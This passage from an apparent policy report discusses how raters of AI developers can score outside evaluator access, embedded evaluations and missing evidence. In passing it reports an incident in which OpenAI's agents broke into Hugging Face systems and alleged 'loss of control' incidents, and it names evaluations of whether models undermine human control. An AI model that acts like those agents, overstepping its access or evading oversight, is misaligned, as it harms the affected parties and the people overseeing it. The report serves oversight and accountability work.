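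The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator covers a realistic case, because few organisations can do this work. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. A rater who noticed only that METR's name was missing might have wrongly blamed OpenAI.

A rater can ask about each exception. If a signatory says its model is comparably safe to an earlier one, it should be able to name that model and the evidence. If it says it found nobody qualified, evaluators can say whether it contacted them. A signatory that releases a model without outside evaluation and cites neither exception has broken a promise, which is a worse sign than the same decision by a company that never signed.

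### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave their evaluators

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies about most of these terms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave some of the fullest answers:

| Term | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest access to the model | Helpful-only or base model, with visible reasoning for evaluators who need it | Model with the filters for the tester's subject switched off |
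| Limits on use | Higher than a customer's, but capped | Higher than a customer's where needed, but capped |
| Money | Usage credits for all. OpenAI lists only METR and the British and American government bodies as having no financial ties to it. | Pays testers |
| Publication | Evaluators need approval to publish results from before release | Google DeepMind publishes a summary and has the final say on its content |

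The longest continuous access that OpenAI gave an evaluator before the release was between two and three weeks. Charnock and colleagues require four working weeks for AL1, so this access falls short. Google DeepMind's testers didn't reach AL1 either, because they had no helpful-only model.

A single level can hide how much a developer shared as well as how much it withheld. OpenAI showed the UK institute the design of its monitoring system and its internal policy on biological content, which the institute used to look for weaknesses. Few evaluators get such information, and a scale based only on the number of days would give OpenAI no credit for sharing it.

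Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for details of its outside testing. All these answers are the companies' own accounts, and evaluators may remember the terms differently.

OpenAI's control over publication has limits, because once a model is public, evaluators can test it like anyone else and publish without permission. OpenAI also pointed out that METR had published work from a pre-release evaluation, and that METR had said OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions. A right of approval therefore doesn't prove that a developer suppressed anything, but readers can't tell whether it did unless the evaluator is free to say what the developer removed.

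### The September pledges

Outside evaluators usually arrive shortly before a release, after the developer has made most of its decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some of them in earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

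Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They could therefore find out what a developer tested before a release and who could have stopped the release, which outside testing cannot establish.

On 18 September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard, but a partnership this large gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic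 concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four measures is independent evaluation, which Anthropic describes as a pledge by the companies to partner with outside auditors or evaluators. As Reuters reported, the one-page accord doesn't say how those auditors or evaluators should carry out reviews. A company could keep this promise by granting AL1, AL3, or much less access than either, so a rater shouldn't treat a signature as evidence of deep access.

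### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. They were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

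The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before had control of their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

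These replies settle only part of the dispute, because a trade secret may also be the evidence a reader needs to judge a risk. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research raised the same problem.

An evaluator may also hold back without any redactions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Both organisations stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. But according to Reuters, they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

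More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, which are broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

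### OpenAI's agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run |
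| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team can examine training data, code and checkpoints relevant to its questions. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees the team can interview, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explains.

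Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

These last rights are important for ratings because they let a rater see that OpenAI withheld something and how much Apollo thinks this matters, even though the rater can't see what was withheld. Without them, a report with its worst findings removed could look the same as one that never had any serious findings.

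METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have only provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's first stay will last six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work that would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

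Goodfire may get the closest look at the models, since it will analyse their internals. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will do less to inform the public.

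### Do the agreements keep the pledge?

Critics argue that the agreements give much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

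The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a research team and sets different terms for each organisation. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, though he considers this check the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that during his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. He has first-hand knowledge, though a dismissed employee may also have a grievance.

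OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools.

The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages wouldn't have normal access. The lack of standards is a fair excuse for starting small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI narrowed a scope that METR had already worked out.

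But these terms go well beyond an ordinary test before release. Apollo has four months, compared with the two to three weeks that OpenAI's evaluators had with GPT-5.5, and will look at training and internal use as well as the finished model. Mowshowitz himself welcomes the programme and calls the investigations valuable. A rater could fairly give OpenAI more credit for this than for its earlier tests, while recording that it hasn't kept its promise.

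A rater might also consider why OpenAI agreed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A careless developer might also invite evaluators in under such pressure, so the invitation is weaker evidence of good practice than one made without it. The evaluators' findings will be better evidence, but if Apollo's four months began with the announcement, its work will not end until March 2027.

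### Why a yes-or-no flag misleads

Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious fault. A short, shallow evaluation finds the fault in 20% of the models that have one, while a long, deep evaluation finds it in 70%. Neither reports a fault that isn't there. In a third arrangement, the evaluation is deep but the developer writes the summary, and it leaves out half of the faults found. If a reader sees a clean result, the chance that the model still has a serious fault is:

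| Evaluation | Who controls the published result | Chance of a serious fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
| Shallow | Evaluator | 26% |
| Deep | Developer | 22% |
| Deep | Evaluator | 11% |

The figures are invented, but they show how much the terms can matter. The reader learns almost nothing from a clean result in the shallow evaluation, yet a yes-or-no flag would give the same mark to all three developers that allowed an evaluation.

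The flag also affects what access developers offer. Partial credit gives them a reason both to start and to go further. If a week of black-box testing earns full credit, a developer gains nothing in the ratings by allowing a month or letting the evaluator publish freely. If narrow access earns no credit, a developer that isn't ready for more has less reason to start.

A safety rating could also reasonably credit a developer for fixing a fault that an evaluator reported in private, as long as the rater has evidence of the fix, but a transparency rating should not.

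METR labels its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership" and its 2025 assessments of DeepSeek's models "No company involvement". These labels are useful because they show whether the developer cooperated without implying that DeepSeek refused anything, though they don't show how much a developer cooperated.

### When the law requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have annual audits starting in 2028, so refusing one will be against the law.

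At present, a developer might turn evaluators away just to save staff time. If refusal brings legal trouble, such a developer will probably comply, and those that still refuse will mostly have stronger motives. In the earlier example of 100 developers, 40 of them weak, 57% of those that refused voluntary access were weak. If only four weak developers and one strong one still refuse once the law requires access, 80% of those refusing are weak.

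Compliance becomes less informative for the same reason. In the voluntary case, 28% of the developers that cooperated were weak. Under the law, 36 of the 95 that cooperate (38%) are weak, close to the 40% among all developers. A rater who gives a large company credit for having an auditor in 2028 will mostly reward it for obeying the law. The auditor's findings would be a better basis for a mark.

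Because the audit measures a company only against its own safety framework, a company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. A rater should therefore read the framework alongside the audit's findings, and mark down a weak framework even if the company followed it perfectly.

SB 315 does little to change two kinds of refusal. Developers too small for the law to cover can still legally turn an auditor away, perhaps because of the cost. A large developer could pass the audit every year and still keep evaluators away from each new model until launch day.

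## How should missing evidence be scored and reported?

A rater that can't find out whether a developer follows a safety practice has six main options: count the gap as zero, leave it out, estimate it from similar companies, cap the grade, withhold the grade, or publish bounds on the score. Counting gaps as zero suits a transparency rating, but bounds suit a safety rating better because they use what the rater knows without guessing at the rest.

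### Six rules for the same gaps

Suppose a safety rating has ten equally weighted indicators. Company A won't cooperate, but the rater has evidence that it meets four of them and fails two. The rater has found nothing on the other four. Company B, a rival, answered every question and scores 60.

If the rater counts missing evidence as zero, Company A scores 40. This rule is simple, and companies can't gain by hiding failures, since hidden and admitted failures both score zero. But if Company A follows any of the four unknown practices, 40 is too low. Readers also can't tell from the score whether Company A is known to fail six indicators.

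If the rater leaves out the unknown indicators, Company A scores 67 for meeting four of the remaining six, which puts it ahead of Company B. This rule rewards companies for hiding failures. If Company A fails all four unknown indicators, full disclosure would lower its score by 27 points, to 40. Hiding its other two failures as well would raise its score to 100.

The rater could also fill the gaps with the average of similar companies. If those companies meet half of the four indicators, Company A gets 20 extra points and ties with Company B at 60. Leapfrog did something similar for hospitals until 2024. Under this rule, any company that is worse than its peers gains by not disclosing evidence. A rater of nine AI developers also has few similar companies to average, and it knows most about those that cooperate.

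NORC's *Assessment of College Rankings* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind leaving missing results out of a score and behind estimating them. Leaving them out is safe if the gaps occur completely at random, as when a computer fault deletes some answers. Estimating them can work if the gaps depend only on things the rater can see, such as a company's size. Neither method is safe if companies withhold results because the results are bad, and a rater of AI developers can't rule that out.

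A cap limits a company's grade until the rater has enough evidence. Suppose the rater leaves missing indicators out of the score but allows no more than 50 points until it has evidence on eight indicators. Company A's score then drops from 67 to 50. A cap stops companies from earning a top grade with a few well-chosen disclosures, and the rater doesn't have to claim that the missing practices don't exist. But the choice of 50 is arbitrary, and the cap has no effect on companies that would score below it. An excellent company that discloses little may also get the same grade as a mediocre one.

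The rater could instead withhold the grade until it has evidence on eight indicators. This avoids publishing a grade that could be wrong, but readers lose a summary of what the rater found on six indicators, including two failures. A company that expects a bad grade can also avoid one by withholding information.

With bounds, the rater publishes Company A's lowest and highest possible scores, here 40 and 80. Company B's score of 60 falls between them, so the rater can't rank the two companies. The rater could still rank Company A below a rival that scored 85, and above one that scored 35.

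The rules also differ in what happens to Company A's score if it discloses one more fact:

| Rule | Score now | If it proves that it meets one more indicator | If it admits that it fails one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count gaps as zero | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Leave gaps out | 67 | 71 | 57 |
| Estimate from similar companies | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Cap at 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Withhold the grade | No grade | No grade | No grade |
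| Publish bounds | 40–80 | 50–80 | 40–70 |

If the rater leaves gaps out or estimates them, an honest admission lowers Company A's score by about five to ten points. The low end of the bounds always equals the score with gaps counted as zero, so proof raises it and an admission doesn't lower it. A rater that publishes bounds can therefore list companies by the low end and give them the same reason to disclose good practices as counting gaps as zero would.

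### Manski's method of bounds

The economist Charles Manski has developed the use of bounds for missing data since the late 1980s. He starts with what the data can establish without any assumption about the missing part. In the example, let *u* be the share of the four unknown indicators that Company A meets. Its score is then:

100 × (0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × *u*) = 40 + 40*u*

Here 0.6 is the share of indicators with evidence, 4/6 is the share of those that Company A meets, and 0.4 is the share without evidence. The rater knows only that *u* lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 40 and 80. The width of the range always equals the weight of the indicators without evidence. If those four indicators carried 60% of the weight, the range would be 60 points wide.

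A rater can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that Company A does no better where it is silent than where there is evidence, because companies prefer to disclose good news. Company A meets two-thirds of the indicators that have evidence, so it can meet at most two of the other four (three would be 75%). The range shrinks to 40–60, and Company A can at best tie with Company B. Leaving out the gaps gives a score of 67, which is too high under this assumption.

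The assumption could be wrong, for example if Company A has good practices but no staff to write them up. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The rater should therefore publish the full range first, with any narrower range and its assumption next to it, so that readers who reject the assumption can ignore the narrower range.

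Publishing the midpoint of 60 as a best guess would bring back the problem of hidden failures. Company A would get credit for half of the unknown indicators, so each failure it hides would add five points to its score.

Bounds account only for missing evidence, but the evidence the rater has may also be wrong. Company B's 60, for example, relies on the company's own answers, so its true score could be lower.

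### CDP's F for missing information

The non-profit CDP asks companies about their environmental effects on behalf of investors and customers. Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022) reports that just over 330 companies made the A list that year, while more than 29,500 got an F because they didn't respond or supplied too little information.

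CDP explained that an F "is not a reflection of a company’s environmental stewardship." But most people read an F as the worst grade for performance, and few will look up the explanation. An investor who saw only the letters could easily conclude that a silent company was doing more damage than one with a D-.

For 2025, CDP scores companies from A to D- and labels those that didn't supply enough information "Did not disclose". This label is harder to misread, but it covers both companies that ignored the request and companies that answered too briefly. A company can also go unscored because it answered late or in a language that CDP doesn't score. CDP tells the company the reason privately, but a rater of AI developers should publish it.

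CDP also caps scores by requiring a company to meet certain "Essential Criteria" to reach each level, however well it does elsewhere. A safety rater could likewise withhold an A without evidence of outside testing before release. CDP publishes its criteria, so companies know what the next level requires.

CDP says its scores reflect the quality of disclosure and the company's maturity, rather than absolute environmental performance. It can therefore justify ignoring a silent company's public record more easily than a rater that claims to grade safety can.

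### U.S. News and Reed College

The magazine U.S. News ranks nearly 1,700 American colleges whether or not they answer its survey. Its formula uses data that all colleges report or that the magazine can get from third parties, according to *MIT, Harvard in the top 5 of U.S. News 2026 Best Colleges* (U.S. News & World Report, 2025).

When a college leaves a survey question blank, U.S. News uses the equivalent figure from a federal database, as NORC explains. Colleges that receive federal student aid must report data to it. If a college reports test scores for fewer than half of its students, U.S. News leaves test scores out and gives more weight to graduation rates. The federal figures are better than an average of similar colleges because they describe the college itself, but AI raters have no comparable database.

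Reed College stopped answering the U.S. News & World Report rankings survey in 1995, after the Wall Street Journal reported that colleges were manipulating their figures. Reed's *College Rankings* claims that the magazine gave the college the lowest possible score in several areas the next year and moved it to the bottom tier.

It isn't clear what rule U.S. News applied later. Reed's Chris Lydgate has given two accounts of a 2014 conference talk on the matter by Robert Morse, U.S. News's director of data research. In *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*, Lydgate (2019) wrote that Morse claimed U.S. News simply uses public databases for colleges that don't respond. In an earlier account, he wrote that Morse revealed that U.S. News sets some of these colleges' figures one standard deviation below the average. If a figure follows a bell curve, that would put a college behind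 about 84% of the others.

Three Reed students tried to recompute the college's rank in *A True Lie about Reed College* (Cruger, Qiu and Du, 2019). They couldn't rerun the formula because U.S. News doesn't publish all of it. Instead, they fitted two statistical models to the scores of liberal arts colleges, using federal data where possible, and predicted what Reed should have scored:

| Ranking | U.S. News score | Predicted score | 95% prediction interval | U.S. News rank | Predicted rank |
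|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65 | 72 | 66–77 | 54 | 37 |
| 2019 | 60 | 77 | 71–82 | 90 | 36 |

Among the colleges the students tested, only Reed's score fell outside the interval. The clearest discrepancy was in financial resources, where U.S. News ranked Reed 169th out of 173 colleges in 2019. Reed spent $54,567 per student, while Earlham College spent $47,956 and ranked 50th. The students calculated that Reed should have ranked 30th.

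Their results are good evidence that U.S. News didn't rank Reed on the federal figures alone, but much weaker evidence of a general penalty for not returning the survey, which is how Lydgate presents them. Berea College, the only other college in their 2009 data that hadn't returned the survey, scored about as well as the models predicted. For 2019 the students assumed that Reed was the only such college in their data, although 8% of all ranked colleges hadn't returned the survey. They found no systematic penalty. The students also had a personal interest in Reed's rank. Reed College's *The Ominous Cracks in the US News College Ranking System* reports that U.S. News called their analysis "inaccurate".

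Lydgate also reports that St. John's College in Maryland rose from 123rd to 56th in 2014, when it began to cooperate. Its teaching can hardly have improved that much in a year, so the rank probably depended heavily on whether the college cooperated.

People needed statistical models to check Reed's rank because U.S. News had not published its full formula and the source of every figure. Raters of AI developers can avoid such disputes by marking each indicator as known or estimated and publishing their rule for making estimates.

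### AI Assurance Levels

Besides the range, readers need to know how thoroughly anyone has checked the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | What auditors can use | Usual length | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, plus some non-public information | A few weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
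| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Months | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, and any process or decision | Several years | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Also hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

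In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels needed more research.

The assurance level shows how confident the auditors are in their verdict, whether it is good or bad. A developer that gave auditors access to everything and turned out to be careless would deserve a high assurance level and a low grade.

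A rating based only on public information falls below AAL-1, which requires some non-public information, so a rater would need to add a lower level for evidence that anyone can obtain. Survey answers alone don't raise a rating to AAL-1. Auditors at that level also rely heavily on the company's statements, but they can interview key staff and test versions of the model that customers never see.

A single level also works badly for developers that publish their weights. Anyone can examine the internals of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is deeper access to the model than AAL-1 requires, but outsiders have almost no non-public information about the company. Brundage and colleagues list access to the system and access to the organisation separately, and a rater could score each one separately. This would also help readers avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, such as treating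 a good result for one model as proof that the whole company is careful.

### A model entry

The entry below shows how a rater could report on Company A. On its scale, D starts at 40, C at 60 and B at 80.

| Item | Entry for Company A |
|---|---|
| Safety grade | D to B (40–80) |
| Indicators | Meets four and fails two. Unknown: outside testing before release, security of model weights, monitoring of internal use, protection of whistleblowers |
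| Depth of evidence on the model | Independent tests through a customer account (below AAL-1) |
| Depth of evidence on the company | Public documents only (below AAL-1) |
| Rater's survey | Sent 2 March, reminder 16 March, no answer by 1 April |
| Access before release | An evaluator asked on 4 May for two weeks with the model A-2. Company A declined on 8 May and released the model on 20 May |
| Government involvement | None known |
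| Reason given | Survey: none. Access: "No time before release" |
| Company's reply | Received the draft on 1 June and disputed one failed indicator on 10 June. The rater kept its finding and links to the full reply |
| Valid until | 1 December, or Company A's next major model if that comes first |

The entry reports the survey and the request for access separately, much as European credit agencies must do for participation and access. The dates help readers judge the refusal. Company A received the request 16 days before the release, which left just enough time for two weeks of testing. The rater can't check whether Company A's reason is true, so it quotes the reason. It also names the four unknown indicators so that customers know what to ask.

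Other raters already let organisations correct mistakes. U.S. News & World Report gives colleges about two weeks to check the data they submitted, and CDP accepts appeals for six weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors hear companies' objections and record them where appropriate, without letting companies influence the conclusions. A company that was silent earlier may respond at this stage, as Anthropic and DeepSeek did when Stanford's team sent them their scores. If Company A proved that it protects whistleblowers, its range would become 50–80.

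The expiry date follows another of their recommendations, that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

Brundage and colleagues go further than this entry by arguing that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The two financial auditing standards they cite in support are milder than that. An accountant who can't get enough evidence generally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and keeps an adverse opinion for accounts that the evidence shows to be seriously wrong. A rater that wants to draw an adverse inference about Company A can publish the narrower range of 40–60 next to the full one and explain why.

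### Do ranges make silence too easy?

Critics of ranges can object that they are hard to use and reduce the pressure on silent companies. A ministry choosing between Company A and Company B wants to know which is safer, and Company A could advertise that it scores "up to 80".

The range is more useful if the ministry sets a minimum score. If it requires 50 points, Company B qualifies and Company A has not yet shown that it does. The ministry can choose Company B, or tell Company A that proof of one more practice would be enough. A range can still be too wide to help. If a company meets one indicator, fails one and says nothing about the other eight, its range is 10–90. The rater should then publish the two findings and say that it can't give a grade.

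Other ratings offer mixed evidence on whether harsh treatment makes organisations disclose. St. John's began to cooperate and rose 67 places, which gives other colleges a strong reason to answer. But Reed has refused to cooperate since 1995, and Colorado College withdrew even though it expected U.S. News to use incomplete data and rank it lower. In 2022, 29,500 companies gave CDP too little information despite the threat of an F. In 2025, CDP had no F on its scale and still received disclosures from more than 22,100 companies.

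Colleges' response rate to U.S. News fell from 92% for the 2019 rankings to 79% in 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes*. This may be because U.S. News can now get more of its data elsewhere, so colleges have less to lose by not answering. If so, AI developers might also answer less often if they had less to lose.

A rater can keep some of the pressure on companies by listing them in order of the low end of their ranges. Company A would then appear at 40, below Company B, until it showed that it deserved a higher score. The rater can also penalize silence without changing the grade. *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology* (Kelchen, 2023) reports that since 2023 U.S. News has discarded ratings of other colleges from any college that didn't return its survey. The silent college's own reputation score is unaffected.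 An AI rater could similarly consult only cooperating developers about the next edition's indicators, though it would have to prevent them from skewing the indicators in their own favour.

Even so, a range probably puts less pressure on a silent company than a published score of 40 would. A safety rater should accept the weaker pressure, because the 40 might be false. The Florida judge ruled against Leapfrog for assigning low scores without evidence.
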